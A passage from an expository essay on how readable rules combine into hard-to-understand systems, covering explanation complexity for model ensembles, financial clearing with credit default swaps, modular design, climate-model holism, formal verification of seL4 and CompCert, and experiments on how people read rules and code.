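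Subset-sum is hard only when the weights have many digits, which limits what this proof shows about hand-written rules. A form with 100 boxes can be filled in 2^100 ways, but a computer can avoid trying them all by going through the boxes in order and keeping a list of the totals reachable so far. If no box is worth more than 1,000 points, there are at most about 100,000 totals, and the job takes around ten million steps. For two models with different weights, the computer can list pairs of totals instead.

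This result therefore matters little for a bank with two scorecards that award points from 0 to 100. It matters more for weights that a machine has fitted to many decimal places. Rounding them would make the calculation easy, but a slightly different number can have a different explanation, as the change from 12 to 11 shows.

### Trees, solvers and readers

A small number of trees is much easier to explain than two linear models with long weights. Each end point of a tree has a list of facts that lead to it. To explain a vote among three trees with 100 end points each, a computer can go through the million ways of choosing one end point from each tree, discard the combinations whose facts contradict each other, and check how the rest vote. To find the smallest change that would reverse a decision about an applicant, it searches the combinations with the opposite result for the one that differs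 from the applicant in the fewest facts.

This makes four of the five questions fast to answer for any fixed number of trees. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is already hard for one tree. A linear model has no comparable list of end points, because there may be an enormous number of ways to barely reach its threshold.

However, "small" has to mean very small. Fifty trees with 100 end points each have 10^100 combinations of end points, and random forests often contain more than fifty trees.

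Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally better than many shallow ones. This is roughly the opposite of the usual advice to keep trees shallow for human readers. A loan officer might struggle to follow a tree with twenty levels that a computer can process easily.

Hardness results also describe the worst case. If the usual beliefs about complexity are right, no fast method handles every ensemble, but a particular ensemble may be easy. Bassan and colleagues cite several groups that explain tree ensembles by translating them into logical formulas and passing these to solvers, programs that search for values that satisfy a formula. Solvers often succeed on problems that are hard in theory.

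People can also find shortcuts. If every weight in a points system is even and the target is odd, a reader can see immediately that no selection of weights will add up to the target, however long the list is.

Conversely, a computer might find a sufficient reason in a second and return a list of 300 facts that nobody could use. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim only that their definition of interpretability partly agrees with what people in the field already believed, not that it is the right one, and they note that it depends on which questions one picks. This work continues in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), which turns to probabilistic explanations, and *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a language for putting questions to a classifier.

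The proofs establish that explaining a combination can be of a different order of difficulty from explaining its parts, even if the combination only takes a vote among them. Experiments are needed to find out how long an explanation people can follow.

### Clearing a network of debts

Members of a network of debts affect each other, unlike members of a vote. A statement such as "A owes B £100 million" is as readable as a rule can be, but if some banks run short of money, what A can pay may depend on what B pays, which may depend on what A pays.

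Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, studied how to settle all such debts at once. A bank must pay in full if it can. Otherwise it defaults and must pay out everything it has, divided among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. A set of payments *clears* the network if it meets these requirements at every bank. They proved that clearing payments always exist, that they are unique under mild conditions, and that a computer can find them quickly. A later paper, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems: Properties of Equilibria* (2022), shows that the payments are unique even without those conditions, as long as at least one firm in the network has some cash.

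Suppose bank A has £20 million in cash and owes bank B £100 million. B has £30 million in cash, and owes £60 million to A and £60 million to its depositors. The calculation starts from the assumption that nobody defaults.

1. If everyone pays in full, A has £20 million plus B's £60 million. This is less than the £100 million it owes, so A defaults.
2. If only A defaults, it pays B £80 million. B then has £110 million but owes £120 million, so B defaults as well.
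3. If both default and B pays a fraction r of its debts, A pays 20 + 60r. B then has 50 + 60r, which must equal 120r. So r is 5/6, A pays £70 million, and the depositors get £50 million.

Each round either finds a new default or ends the calculation, so 100 banks need at most 100 rounds. This combination of readable parts remains predictable to someone with a computer and a complete list of debts and cash. In 2013, L. C. G. Rogers and Luitgard Veraart extended the method to banks that lose part of their assets when they default, for example through legal fees or hurried sales.

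The method works because, in a network of debts, giving one bank more money never leaves another with less. Once a bank defaults in the calculation, it stays in default in all later rounds.

### Networks with no answer, or several

A *credit default swap* breaks this pattern because it can let one bank gain when another fails. It is a contract in which the seller compensates the holder if a third party fails to pay its debts. If the swap covers £2 million and the third party pays only 75% of what it owes, the holder receives 25% of £2 million, or £500,000.

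Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017), in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps*, examined how these swaps affect clearing. A network with swaps may have no clearing payments. In a small example, bank B owes bank A £1 million, and A owes an outside creditor £1 million. Neither has money of its own, but B holds a £2 million swap on A, sold by a bank that can always pay. Any bank that defaults loses half its assets.

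- If A pays in full, the swap pays nothing. B has nothing to give A, so A can't pay.
- If A defaults, it pays at most half of what it owes, so the swap pays B at least £1 million. B then pays A in full, and A can pay after all.

Each possibility leads to the other. If default caused no losses, an intermediate outcome would be possible, in which A would pay two-thirds of its debt, the swap would pay B two-thirds of a million, and B would pass this on to A. The loss on default rules this out.

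Other networks have more than one consistent outcome. Suppose banks U and V have no money and each owes £1 million to an outsider. U holds a £2 million swap on V, V holds a £1 million swap on U, and defaulting costs nothing. If V defaults, U collects £2 million and pays its debt. V's swap then pays nothing, so V can't pay its own debt. The contracts also allow the reverse, in which U pays nothing and V pays in full, so a regulator who has read every contract and knows every balance still can't tell which bank will fail.

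This problem is different from slow calculation. Each contract is clear on its own, but the contracts do not pass Humphreys's test of combination, because together they give either no result or two different ones. In practice somebody would pay something, because payments happen in some order and courts or governments can intervene. But the order or the intervention would then decide who fails, and the contracts specify neither.

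### Banks as logic gates

Schuldenzucker and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a network with swaps has a solution is NP-complete if defaulting banks lose some of their assets. They did this by building logic circuits out of banks.

Pairs like U and V act as switches, because V pays either everything or nothing. A bank that owes £1 million, has no cash, and holds £2 million swaps on two other banks acts as a NAND gate, because it pays in full if either of them fails completely and pays nothing if both are sound. Any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates alone. Finally, they attach a network like the one with no answer, arranged so that its contradiction disappears only if the circuit's output is "true". The whole network therefore has a solution exactly when some setting of the switches makes the output true, and deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-complete.

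The proof still works if small errors are acceptable, so the problem is hard even without demanding exact figures. Even deciding whether a given bank defaults in some approximate solution is hard.

If defaulting costs nothing, a solution always exists, but the proof doesn't show how to find it. Finding even a good approximation is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, and nobody knows a fast method for the hardest problems in that class. *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps* (2026) reports later work by Ioannidis, de Keijzer and Ventre, who showed that some solutions are irrational numbers and that finding an exact solution is among the hardest problems in another class, FIXP.

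These results matter to regulators because stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a crisis, may have to clear a network thousands of times under different assumptions. Schuldenzucker and colleagues mention a European Central Bank framework that covers 144 banks. There are more than 10^43 possible sets of defaulting banks in a network that size, so a computer can't try them all. But real banks don't arrange their swaps into logic circuits, and the proof doesn't show that any actual banking system is hard to clear.

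The hardness depends on *naked* swaps, where the holder has no matching loan to the third party. All the swaps in the examples above are naked. A holder who has lent the third party the same amount gains from the swap only what it loses on the loan, so it never profits from the failure. If every swap is covered in this way, a solution always exists, and a simple procedure quickly approximates it.

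Readability therefore depends more on which combinations of contracts the rules permit than on how complicated each contract is. But banning naked swaps would be a large change. Schuldenzucker and colleagues know of no study measuring how common naked swaps are, but cite an estimate by New York's insurance superintendent after the 2008 crisis that 80% of outstanding swaps were speculative.

### Small errors about contracts

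Clearing also assumes that someone has a correct list of the contracts. Stefano Battiston and colleagues showed in *The price of complexity in financial networks* (2016) that small errors in knowledge of the network of contracts can lead to large errors in the estimated probability that the financial system fails.

A chain of five banks shows one way a small error can grow. Each bank owes the next £100 million, the last owes the same to an outside creditor, and a bank that defaults loses half its assets. The first bank has £100 million in cash, and the others have only what the previous bank pays them. With these figures, every bank pays in full. But if the regulator has overlooked a £1 million cost at the first bank, that bank has only £99 million, so it defaults and pays £49.5 million. The second bank then defaults and pays half of that, and so on down the chain. The outside creditor gets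 about £3 million instead of the £100 million the regulator expected.

Nothing here is hard to compute, and an investigator could explain the result afterwards in a few sentences. The regulator failed to predict it because a 1% error pushed a bank over a threshold, and the consequences spread through the network. More computing power would have helped only if the regulator had used it to test how the forecast changed with slightly different figures.

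### Pools of loans that buyers cannot check

In a market, a seller may also want the combination to be unreadable. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) asked whether a seller can hide bad loans in a financial product while showing buyers every part.

They begin with a deliberately artificial contract. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors from the product takes longer. For a number with 1,000 digits, no known computer could do it in a reasonable time. A seller could multiply two long numbers and write a contract that pays if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of a factor. The contract fits in a paragraph and contains no secret terms. The seller knows roughly what it is worth, but even a large investment bank could not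 estimate its value.

Their main example is closer to real products. A seller holds many classes of loans. A class might be the loans in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", in which every loan will default, and only the seller knows which. In the other classes, each loan defaults with probability one half. The seller divides the loans into pools and sells products that each pay a fixed sum unless too many loans in their pool default.

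If the seller assigns loans to pools at random, the lemons spread out and do little damage. But the seller can concentrate them in a few pools. For example, suppose a product is based on a pool of 100 loans and pays unless more than 60 default. Without lemons, about 50 loans default on average, and the product has roughly a 2% chance of failing. Ten lemons raise the average to 55 and the chance of failure to about 12%.

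Arora and colleagues assume that buyers can see the composition of every pool. Rigged products would share suspiciously many loans from the same classes, so a buyer with unlimited time could check every possible set of lemon classes to see whether any group of products contains too many of them. With 1,000 classes and 20 lemons, there are more than 10^41 sets to check. Finding a rigged group quickly would amount to finding an unusually dense cluster hidden in a large random network, which computer scientists believe is intractable.

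So disclosure doesn't remove this kind of opacity, even though the buyers are experts and the seller has published everything except which loans are bad. The seller can read the arrangement easily because they made it. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that the seller cheated even after the loans have defaulted.

The usual reply to hardness results, that computers can often solve NP-hard problems in practice, is weaker here. *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a Healthy Algorithms blog post about the paper, credits that observation to Mike Trick but points out that Arora and colleagues don't rely on worst cases. They assume that hidden clusters are hard to find even in typical random networks. This assumption brings their result closer to a real market, but it is stronger than the belief that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, so it is more likely to be wrong.

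They also show how to avoid this problem in the simple setting of the example, by designing derivatives that a seller can't profitably tamper with. Buyers would then not need to search for hidden clusters.

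## Whether modular design and formal proof keep large programs readable

Readers can have less to check in a program if its parts can affect each other only in limited ways. *Modularity* is the division of a system into parts that interact only through narrow, stated interfaces. It is probably the best reason to think that a large system of readable rules can stay readable.

Dividing a program into modules can greatly reduce the checking a reviewer has to do, provided the modules are really separate. The 10,000 rules in the earlier example form nearly 50 million pairs, which would take 95 years to check at a minute each. Suppose we divide the rules into 100 modules of 100, and rules in different modules can affect each other only through the modules' interfaces. The reviewer then has to check 495,000 pairs of rules inside the modules and 4,950 pairs of modules, which would take less than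 a year at the same rate.

### Near-decomposability

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the advantage of building in stages with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, the watchmaker puts down his work and the unfinished piece falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, so he loses everything he has added. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He must complete 111 assemblies per watch instead of one, but he loses only a small part of his work when the telephone rings.

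Suppose either man has a 1% chance of getting a call each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch without a call about 43 times in a million attempts (0.99^1000), while Hora completes nine out of ten assemblies. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. The exact ratio is closer to 2,000, because Simon counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most run to ten. Tempus places some 2.3 million parts for each finished watch, while Hora places fewer than 1,200.

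The parable is about how complex things get built, and Simon uses *near-decomposability* to explain how people can understand them. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not negligible. Each part then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

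His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions between the cubicles in each room insulate badly. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room reaches an even temperature within hours, while differences between rooms last for days. After those first hours, one thermometer per room is enough to measure temperatures throughout the building.

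Simon states this exactly with a table of numbers, in which r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. If we list the cubicles room by room, all the large numbers fall in square blocks along the table's diagonal, and no number outside the blocks exceeds some small limit ε. Simon and Albert Ando had proved that systems with such a table behave as described.

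Simon acknowledges that very few conceivable systems have this property, though he thinks it is common in nature. He also suggests that people may fail to notice or understand complex systems that lack it, because the calculations would exceed their memory. If so, the systems we understand are a biased sample and can't show that complex systems in general are understandable.

The little heat that gets through the building's thick walls can change the next room only slightly, but in software a single yes or no from one module can change everything another module does. The two lenders who refused each other's rejected applicants shared only one fact about each person, and that fact decided the outcome. Their connection carried little information but had a strong effect, so Simon's result doesn't apply to it.

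### Information hiding

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) proposed a way to divide programs that doesn't require weak interactions. His example was a small program that indexes titles. It lists each title once for every word in it, moving the first word to the end each time, and sorts the list alphabetically. "Glass box systems" would also appear as "box systems glass" and "systems glass box".

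Parnas divided this program in two ways. The first follows the order of the work, with modules that read, rotate, sort and print the titles, all using shared tables in memory. In the second, each module hides a decision that designers might later change. For example, only one module contains the details of how the program stores the titles, and the others call it to get a particular character of a particular word. Parnas called this *information hiding*. He then worked out which modules designers would have to rewrite for each of five changes they might want.

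| Change | Modules that follow the steps | Modules that hide decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | one | one |
| Whether all titles stay in main memory | all | one |
| How the program packs characters into memory | all | one |
| Whether to store the rotated titles or only an index of them | rotating, sorting, printing | one |
| Whether to sort everything at once or on demand | sorting, printing | one |

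Both versions are modular in the ordinary sense, and Parnas says that the systems most often cited as problems were highly modular too. Dividing a program into modules doesn't help much if the reader of one module has to know how the others work.

Parnas thinks people can understand the first version only as a whole and the second module by module, but he calls this his "subjective judgment". The program was also small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two. His comparison is good evidence about how far changes spread, but only indirect evidence about how much a reader has to know.

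He also points out that the two versions could be identical once translated into machine code. Information hiding can therefore make a program's text easier to survey without changing how the program runs.

### When a reader can ignore the inside of a module

Suppose our lender puts its debt rule in a separate module. According to its stated interface, the module takes a person's yearly income and debts and returns "refuse" if the debts exceed 40% of the income. The module may contain 2,000 lines of code that convert currencies and handle joint loans. Someone reading the rest of the system can rely on the one-sentence description instead of reading those lines, but this is safe only under certain conditions.

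The module must match its one-sentence description for every input it might receive. The rest of the system must also use it correctly. If another module sends the debt module monthly income instead of yearly income, the answer will be wrong even though the debt module works correctly. The modules must not affect each other in unstated ways, such as by changing the same stored total. Simon had to qualify his account of the economy for a similar reason, because consumption has strong links to most other sectors. A database that every module can change creates similar links in software.

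The interface also has to cover whatever the reader wants to know. A debt module that takes ten minutes to answer fits the description above but could halt the lender's work. Timing can also affect security. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that can reveal secret data through small differences in how long a processor takes to access memory. Programmers normally rely on a description of what each instruction does, and that description leaves out most of these differences. A program could therefore be correct by that description and still leak secrets.

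Designers can put more information in the interface, but readers then have more to read. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose that interfaces for software with machine-learned parts state statistical properties, such as how well calibrated a part's outputs are. The design is untested, and they note that it would make the declared interface checkable but would not guarantee that all the reasoning after it is complete.

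Even a perfect interface describes only what one part does. Both lenders followed their stated rules exactly, but their applicant was still stuck in a loop. Someone has to work out from the interfaces how the parts behave together, though this is usually much less work than reading everything behind them.

### Climate models and the location of errors

Climate models are a hard test of modularity because they are large, often contain old code, and have parts that affect each other throughout a run. A global model combines sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. It uses *parameterisations*, which are simplified formulas with adjustable numbers, to represent processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation.

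In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg gave three reasons to think that scientists cannot trace the failures of such models to particular parts, and probably never will.

- *Fuzzy modularity*: the sub-models interact continually, so the result isn't a sum of separate results that someone could check one by one.
- *Kludging*: programmers add inelegant patches that improve the current model, without knowing whether they would work in a different one.
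- *Generative entrenchment*: later parts come to depend on earlier ones, including the patches, which makes old choices hard to undo.

They concluded that a model has to stand or fall as a whole, a position they called confirmation holism.

Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that tuning also erodes modularity. Modellers often choose a number, such as one that controls how much moisture the air takes up, by checking whether the *whole* model matches observations. Errors in different parts can therefore cancel out. For example, if a cloud sub-model reflects three units too much energy and modellers have tuned another sub-model to trap three units too much, the total is right. Correcting only the cloud sub-model would make the total wrong by three units, so the correction would look like a mistake.

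Lenhard contrasts this with Simon's watchmaker Hora, who can finish a unit before he adds it to the watch. A parameterisation makes sense only within a particular model. Similar problems occur outside climate science. In 2014 the Red Bull Formula One team knew that software was causing its engine trouble but couldn't find the setting responsible.

In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Newman blames opacity on poor engineering rather than size. He argues that nobody needs to check every path through well-designed software, because its modular structure helps engineers find and correct errors. Early shortcuts create "technical debt", which leads to errors and maintenance work later. He cites a study in which defects spanning several components needed over 20 times as many changes to correct as other defects.

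Newman (2015), in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*, concedes that fuzzy boundaries may make a model more realistic, although they make it harder to test. Clouds and oceans, for example, affect each other, so a programmer who isolated them from each other would make the model worse.

The two sides also seem to mean different things by a module. Newman is mainly concerned with pieces of code with clean interfaces, like Parnas's modules, and Lenhard and Winsberg with pieces of behaviour that people can assess separately, like Simon's rooms. A program can have the first kind without the second. A programmer can write the Game of Life as a few tidy functions, but changing one cell can still alter the whole later pattern. Similarly, the clouds in a well-engineered model still affect the rest of the model, even if we can tell which code calculates them.

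### Evidence about who is right

In practice, scientists have often succeeded in locating errors. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin 2023) describes a team at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research whose model gave surface temperatures that were too high when they used new emissions data. The team ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to its cloud components.

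In an earlier case from 1995, Peter Gleckler and colleagues examined 15 climate models and found that some implied ocean heat flowing the wrong way across parts of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected that the simulated clouds were the cause, and when they repeated the calculation with corrections from observed cloud effects, the heat no longer flowed the wrong way there.

O'Loughlin also has a different explanation for the failures that Lenhard and Winsberg cite. Those failures came from projects that compared many models, including one with 31 modelling groups. The models differed in many ways at once, and nobody knew all of them in detail. A team with a single model can change one thing at a time, which is much harder across dozens of models from different institutions.

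These cases refute the claim that nobody can trace an error to a part, but they don't refute a weaker version of it. The 300 runs were experiments on the whole model, so the team didn't find the error just by reading the cloud code. Lenhard and Winsberg also wanted scientists to identify how much each part contributes to a failure, and O'Loughlin objects that this standard is obscure. The question of how much each part contributes may sometimes have no answer. If an error occurs only when two faults are both present, fixing either one removes it, and there is no obvious way to divide the blame. *Fixing High ECS Models* (2022) continues the debate, focusing on recent models whose predicted warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide falls outside the consensus range.

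The claims about kludging and entrenchment are also empirical, and historians of the code could check them. O'Loughlin notes that developers sometimes rewrite large parts of a model, which suggests that entrenchment has limits.

Newman's position also needs evidence. It would become true by definition if we called every opaque program badly engineered just because it is opaque. A fairer test would keep size constant and vary the design. Researchers could plant known faults in a tidy and an untidy version of the same model, then measure how often and how quickly engineers find them.

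Nobody seems to have done this for climate models. In 2012, Jon Pipitone and Steve Easterbrook compared the defect records of three climate models with those of three open-source projects, and the climate models did well. This weighs against the view that climate code is badly made, though climate modellers may record fewer of their defects.

### Two verified programs

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input, however many paths the program has. It doesn't rely on engineers to respect their interfaces. Two of the best-known examples date from 2009.

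The first is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between other programs. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The code has about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000, with each step checked by a program called Isabelle. The proof took around 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods, while designing and writing the kernel took just over two. During the proof, the team also found more than 140 bugs in C code it had already tested.

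The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly were correct. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein extended it to the compiled machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

Klein and colleagues note that the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on each other, so seL4 is far from nearly decomposable. Much of their effort went into *invariants*, facts about the kernel's data that must remain true after every operation. A new feature that touches shared data can disturb many invariants, and so many parts of the proof. Verification can succeed without much modularity, but it takes much more work.

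A verified kernel can also make other programs more modular. Later proofs showed that seL4, if correctly configured, prevents a program from changing memory it has no permission to change. Someone reading one program can then ignore many of the ways other programs might interfere with it. This guarantee doesn't cover every channel of interference, and timing is again a difficult one.

The second example is CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy that translates most of the C language into assembly code. Leroy proved that whenever it successfully compiles a program, the result behaves as the original program allows. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Only about 6,000 of those lines, or 14%, describe the compiler's algorithms.

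CompCert translates a program in a series of steps, each with its own proof that it preserves the program's meaning. Each step guarantees what the next one needs, so these proofs combine into a proof that the whole series preserves meaning. A developer who adds a step therefore has to prove something new only about that step, provided the languages on either side of it stay the same.

### Bugs outside the proofs

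Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested this assurance in 2011 with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They reported more than 325 bugs in C compilers. The bugs they found in CompCert were in parts that Leroy's proof didn't cover. In about six years of processor time, they found no case in which its verified parts produced wrong code.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for similar gaps in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading their code and testing them. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and its designers have to allow for messages that arrive late or not at all.

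They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one system, the code that packaged users' requests mishandled special characters, which let a user insert extra commands. In another, a crash in the proving software could make the build tool report that a program had passed verification.

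Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the communication protocols that the proofs covered. Unverified systems often have errors there, so the proofs seem to have worked. The 16 bugs they found came from false assumptions, mostly about a small amount of code at the boundary between the verified and unverified parts. This made the bugs easier to look for, and a testing toolkit the team built for these boundaries could detect 13 of them.

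The sixteen bugs in three research prototypes correspond to the conditions that must hold before readers can ignore the inside of a module. A proof can establish that the module does what its interface specifies, but people still have to check that the specification is right and that everything around the module behaves as the proof assumes. Because the bugs all come from research prototypes, they don't show how common such errors are in commercial systems.

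### Machine-written proofs

Each line of code in seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof and roughly half a day of one person's work. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification much more common by reducing this work. Language models make mistakes, but a proof checker rejects a faulty proof however it was written.

In early 2026, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof assistant Lean, described an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison. A general-purpose AI model had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. It had also proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for data up to a stated size.

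Kiran Gopinathan then tested the result by feeding it large numbers of malformed files. He found a memory error in Lean's supporting software and a way to crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified. As in the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the faults were outside what the theorem covered.

As proofs take less work to produce, reading the theorem also becomes more important. The statement about compression fits on one line, but by itself it would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged. Readers who want to know whether the files get smaller have to notice that the theorem doesn't cover this.

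### What a proof makes transparent

Nobody is likely to survey all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof. Tymoczko had the same worry about the proof of the four-colour theorem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of that proof that the proof assistant Coq could check in full, including the long calculations. People still can't survey every step, but they can survey the statement of the theorem and the core of the checker. The core of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has only about 400 lines.

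A reader who relies on a proof therefore has to understand the specification, the assumptions and the proof checker instead of the code. How much reading this saves depends mostly on the specification. seL4's abstract specification leaves out a lot of detail but still has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. A specification of a single property, such as a ban on writing to protected memory, can be much shorter.

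A proof also gives a limited kind of predictability. Suppose our lender proves that its system never approves anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. That limit holds for every future decision, including those made in situations nobody has imagined, but we still can't work out whether a particular applicant with smaller debts will get a loan before the day's money runs out.

The proof doesn't make decisions traceable, since the lender might keep no logs. It also doesn't explain individual decisions. If the lender refuses an applicant with small debts, somebody still has to read the rules that applied to her to find out why and what she could change.

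## Experiments on people reading rules, models and code

People have to read rules, models or code to find out why a lender refused an applicant or whether a specification is right. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them small examples, usually with the whole example in view, and measuring how quickly and accurately they answer questions.

### Tables, trees and lists

The same rules can take several forms on the page. The three loan rules are a *rule list*, in which each rule applies only if the ones above it didn't. They could also be a tree of yes/no questions, or a *decision table* with a row for each combination of answers:

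| Income below £20,000? | Debts above 40% of income? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | refuse |
| no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | approve |

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) reports a credit-scoring experiment in which inexperienced users answered more accurately with decision tables than with trees or rules, and preferred the tables. The best format may depend on the task, since Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found that people preferred trees to tables for games.

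Each extra yes/no condition also doubles the number of rows in a table, although a designer can merge rows where some of the answers make no difference. An advantage seen with a handful of conditions may therefore disappear in a larger system.

In 2016 Lakkaraju and colleagues compared rule lists with *decision sets*, in which each rule can be understood on its own. People described the model's decisions faster and more accurately when they read decision sets. One likely reason is that each line in a rule list depends on all the lines above it. For example, a reader can't tell when the lender's third rule, "otherwise, approve", applies without reading the first two.

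### What slows down readers of a decision set

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of complexity make a decision set slow to use. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 367 who passed a practice test and never spent more than five minutes on a question. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines would suit various aliens, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge.

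Each question asked participants to predict a recommendation from the rules, check a recommendation the researchers supplied, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation suited it. The researchers varied the number of lines from two to ten, along with the length of each line, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared.

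| Addition to the rules | Extra seconds per correct answer (medicines) | Extra seconds per correct answer (foods) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's result | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts had a clear effect in both settings. The effects of extra lines and terms passed the researchers' strict statistical test in only one setting, and the effect of repetition passed it in neither. An earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), also found that extra lines and new concepts slowed people much more than repetition did.

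None of these additions clearly reduced accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably made up for harder rules by taking longer. Participants made more mistakes on what-if questions than on predictions, and in the experiment on size, the what-if questions also took 14 to 21 seconds longer.

People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the same condition was written out in full in each line that used it. This seems to conflict with the case for modular design, but participants needed every concept to reach the answer, so they had to look up every definition. A reader can often ignore the inside of a module.

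At one second a line, someone could get through 10,000 lines in under three hours, but that rate comes from decision sets of at most ten lines, which people could scan for the line that applied. The extra time people need for defined concepts is probably more relevant to large systems, because their rules often use terms that other rules define, and those definitions may depend on others.

### A model that people can predict but don't correct

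People often read a model to decide whether to trust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with the help of a linear model. The model used either two facts about each flat (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights for these facts, and others saw only its predictions. All versions predicted the same rounded price for every flat but one, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the display.

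The first experiment tested 1,250 people using New York City housing prices. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. This is unsurprising, since they only had to remember about $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, below even those who saw none.

Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. Participants who saw the two weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw only the results of the eight-fact model. On average, participants would have made better estimates by copying the model's predictions.

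The researchers also included a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The model priced it $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical flat with one bathroom, which is far too much. The estimates of people who saw the weights stayed closer to this price than those of people who did not. A second experiment with 750 people and more typical American prices gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimate for every flat before they saw the model. This time, seeing the weights made no clear difference to how well they corrected the mistake. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting it, except among those who got a message warning them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat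 itself.

Visible weights can still help people find mistakes. The researchers designed the three-bathroom flat after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms. They had time to study the model and were looking for a weakness, while the participants were pricing one flat after another. The experiments also tested only one kind of model on one subject, and the participants were members of the public. Property valuers might have done better.

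### Complexity scores for code

In 2017 SonarSource, a company that makes tools for checking code, introduced *cognitive complexity*, a score meant to measure how hard code is to understand without testing it on people. It adds a point for each break in the straight reading order, such as a loop or an if-statement, and another point for each level of nesting around it. A loop scores 1, and an if-statement inside it adds 2, for a total of 3.

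Cognitive complexity takes nesting into account, unlike McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, but neither measure accounts for whether the parts affect each other. The tick-box program, with its 100 separate if-statements, has a cognitive complexity of 100, and 14 if-statements nested inside each other score 105, although most readers would surely find the tick boxes much easier.

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, tested the Cognitive Complexity score on data from ten earlier studies. The 931 participants, who were students and professional programmers, made about 24,000 assessments of 427 pieces of code. Some worked out the code's output, and others answered questions about it, found a bug, filled in missing parts or rated how understandable it was.

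The table shows how the score correlated with the average result for each piece of code. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average correlation | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of understandability | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
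| Time and errors combined | 6 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

People took longer over code with a higher score and rated it as harder, but they got only slightly fewer answers right. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers kept their accuracy up by spending more time, as Lage's participants seem to have done. If that is right, surveyability suffers first as code gets harder, and readers with a deadline would make mistakes they could have avoided with more time.

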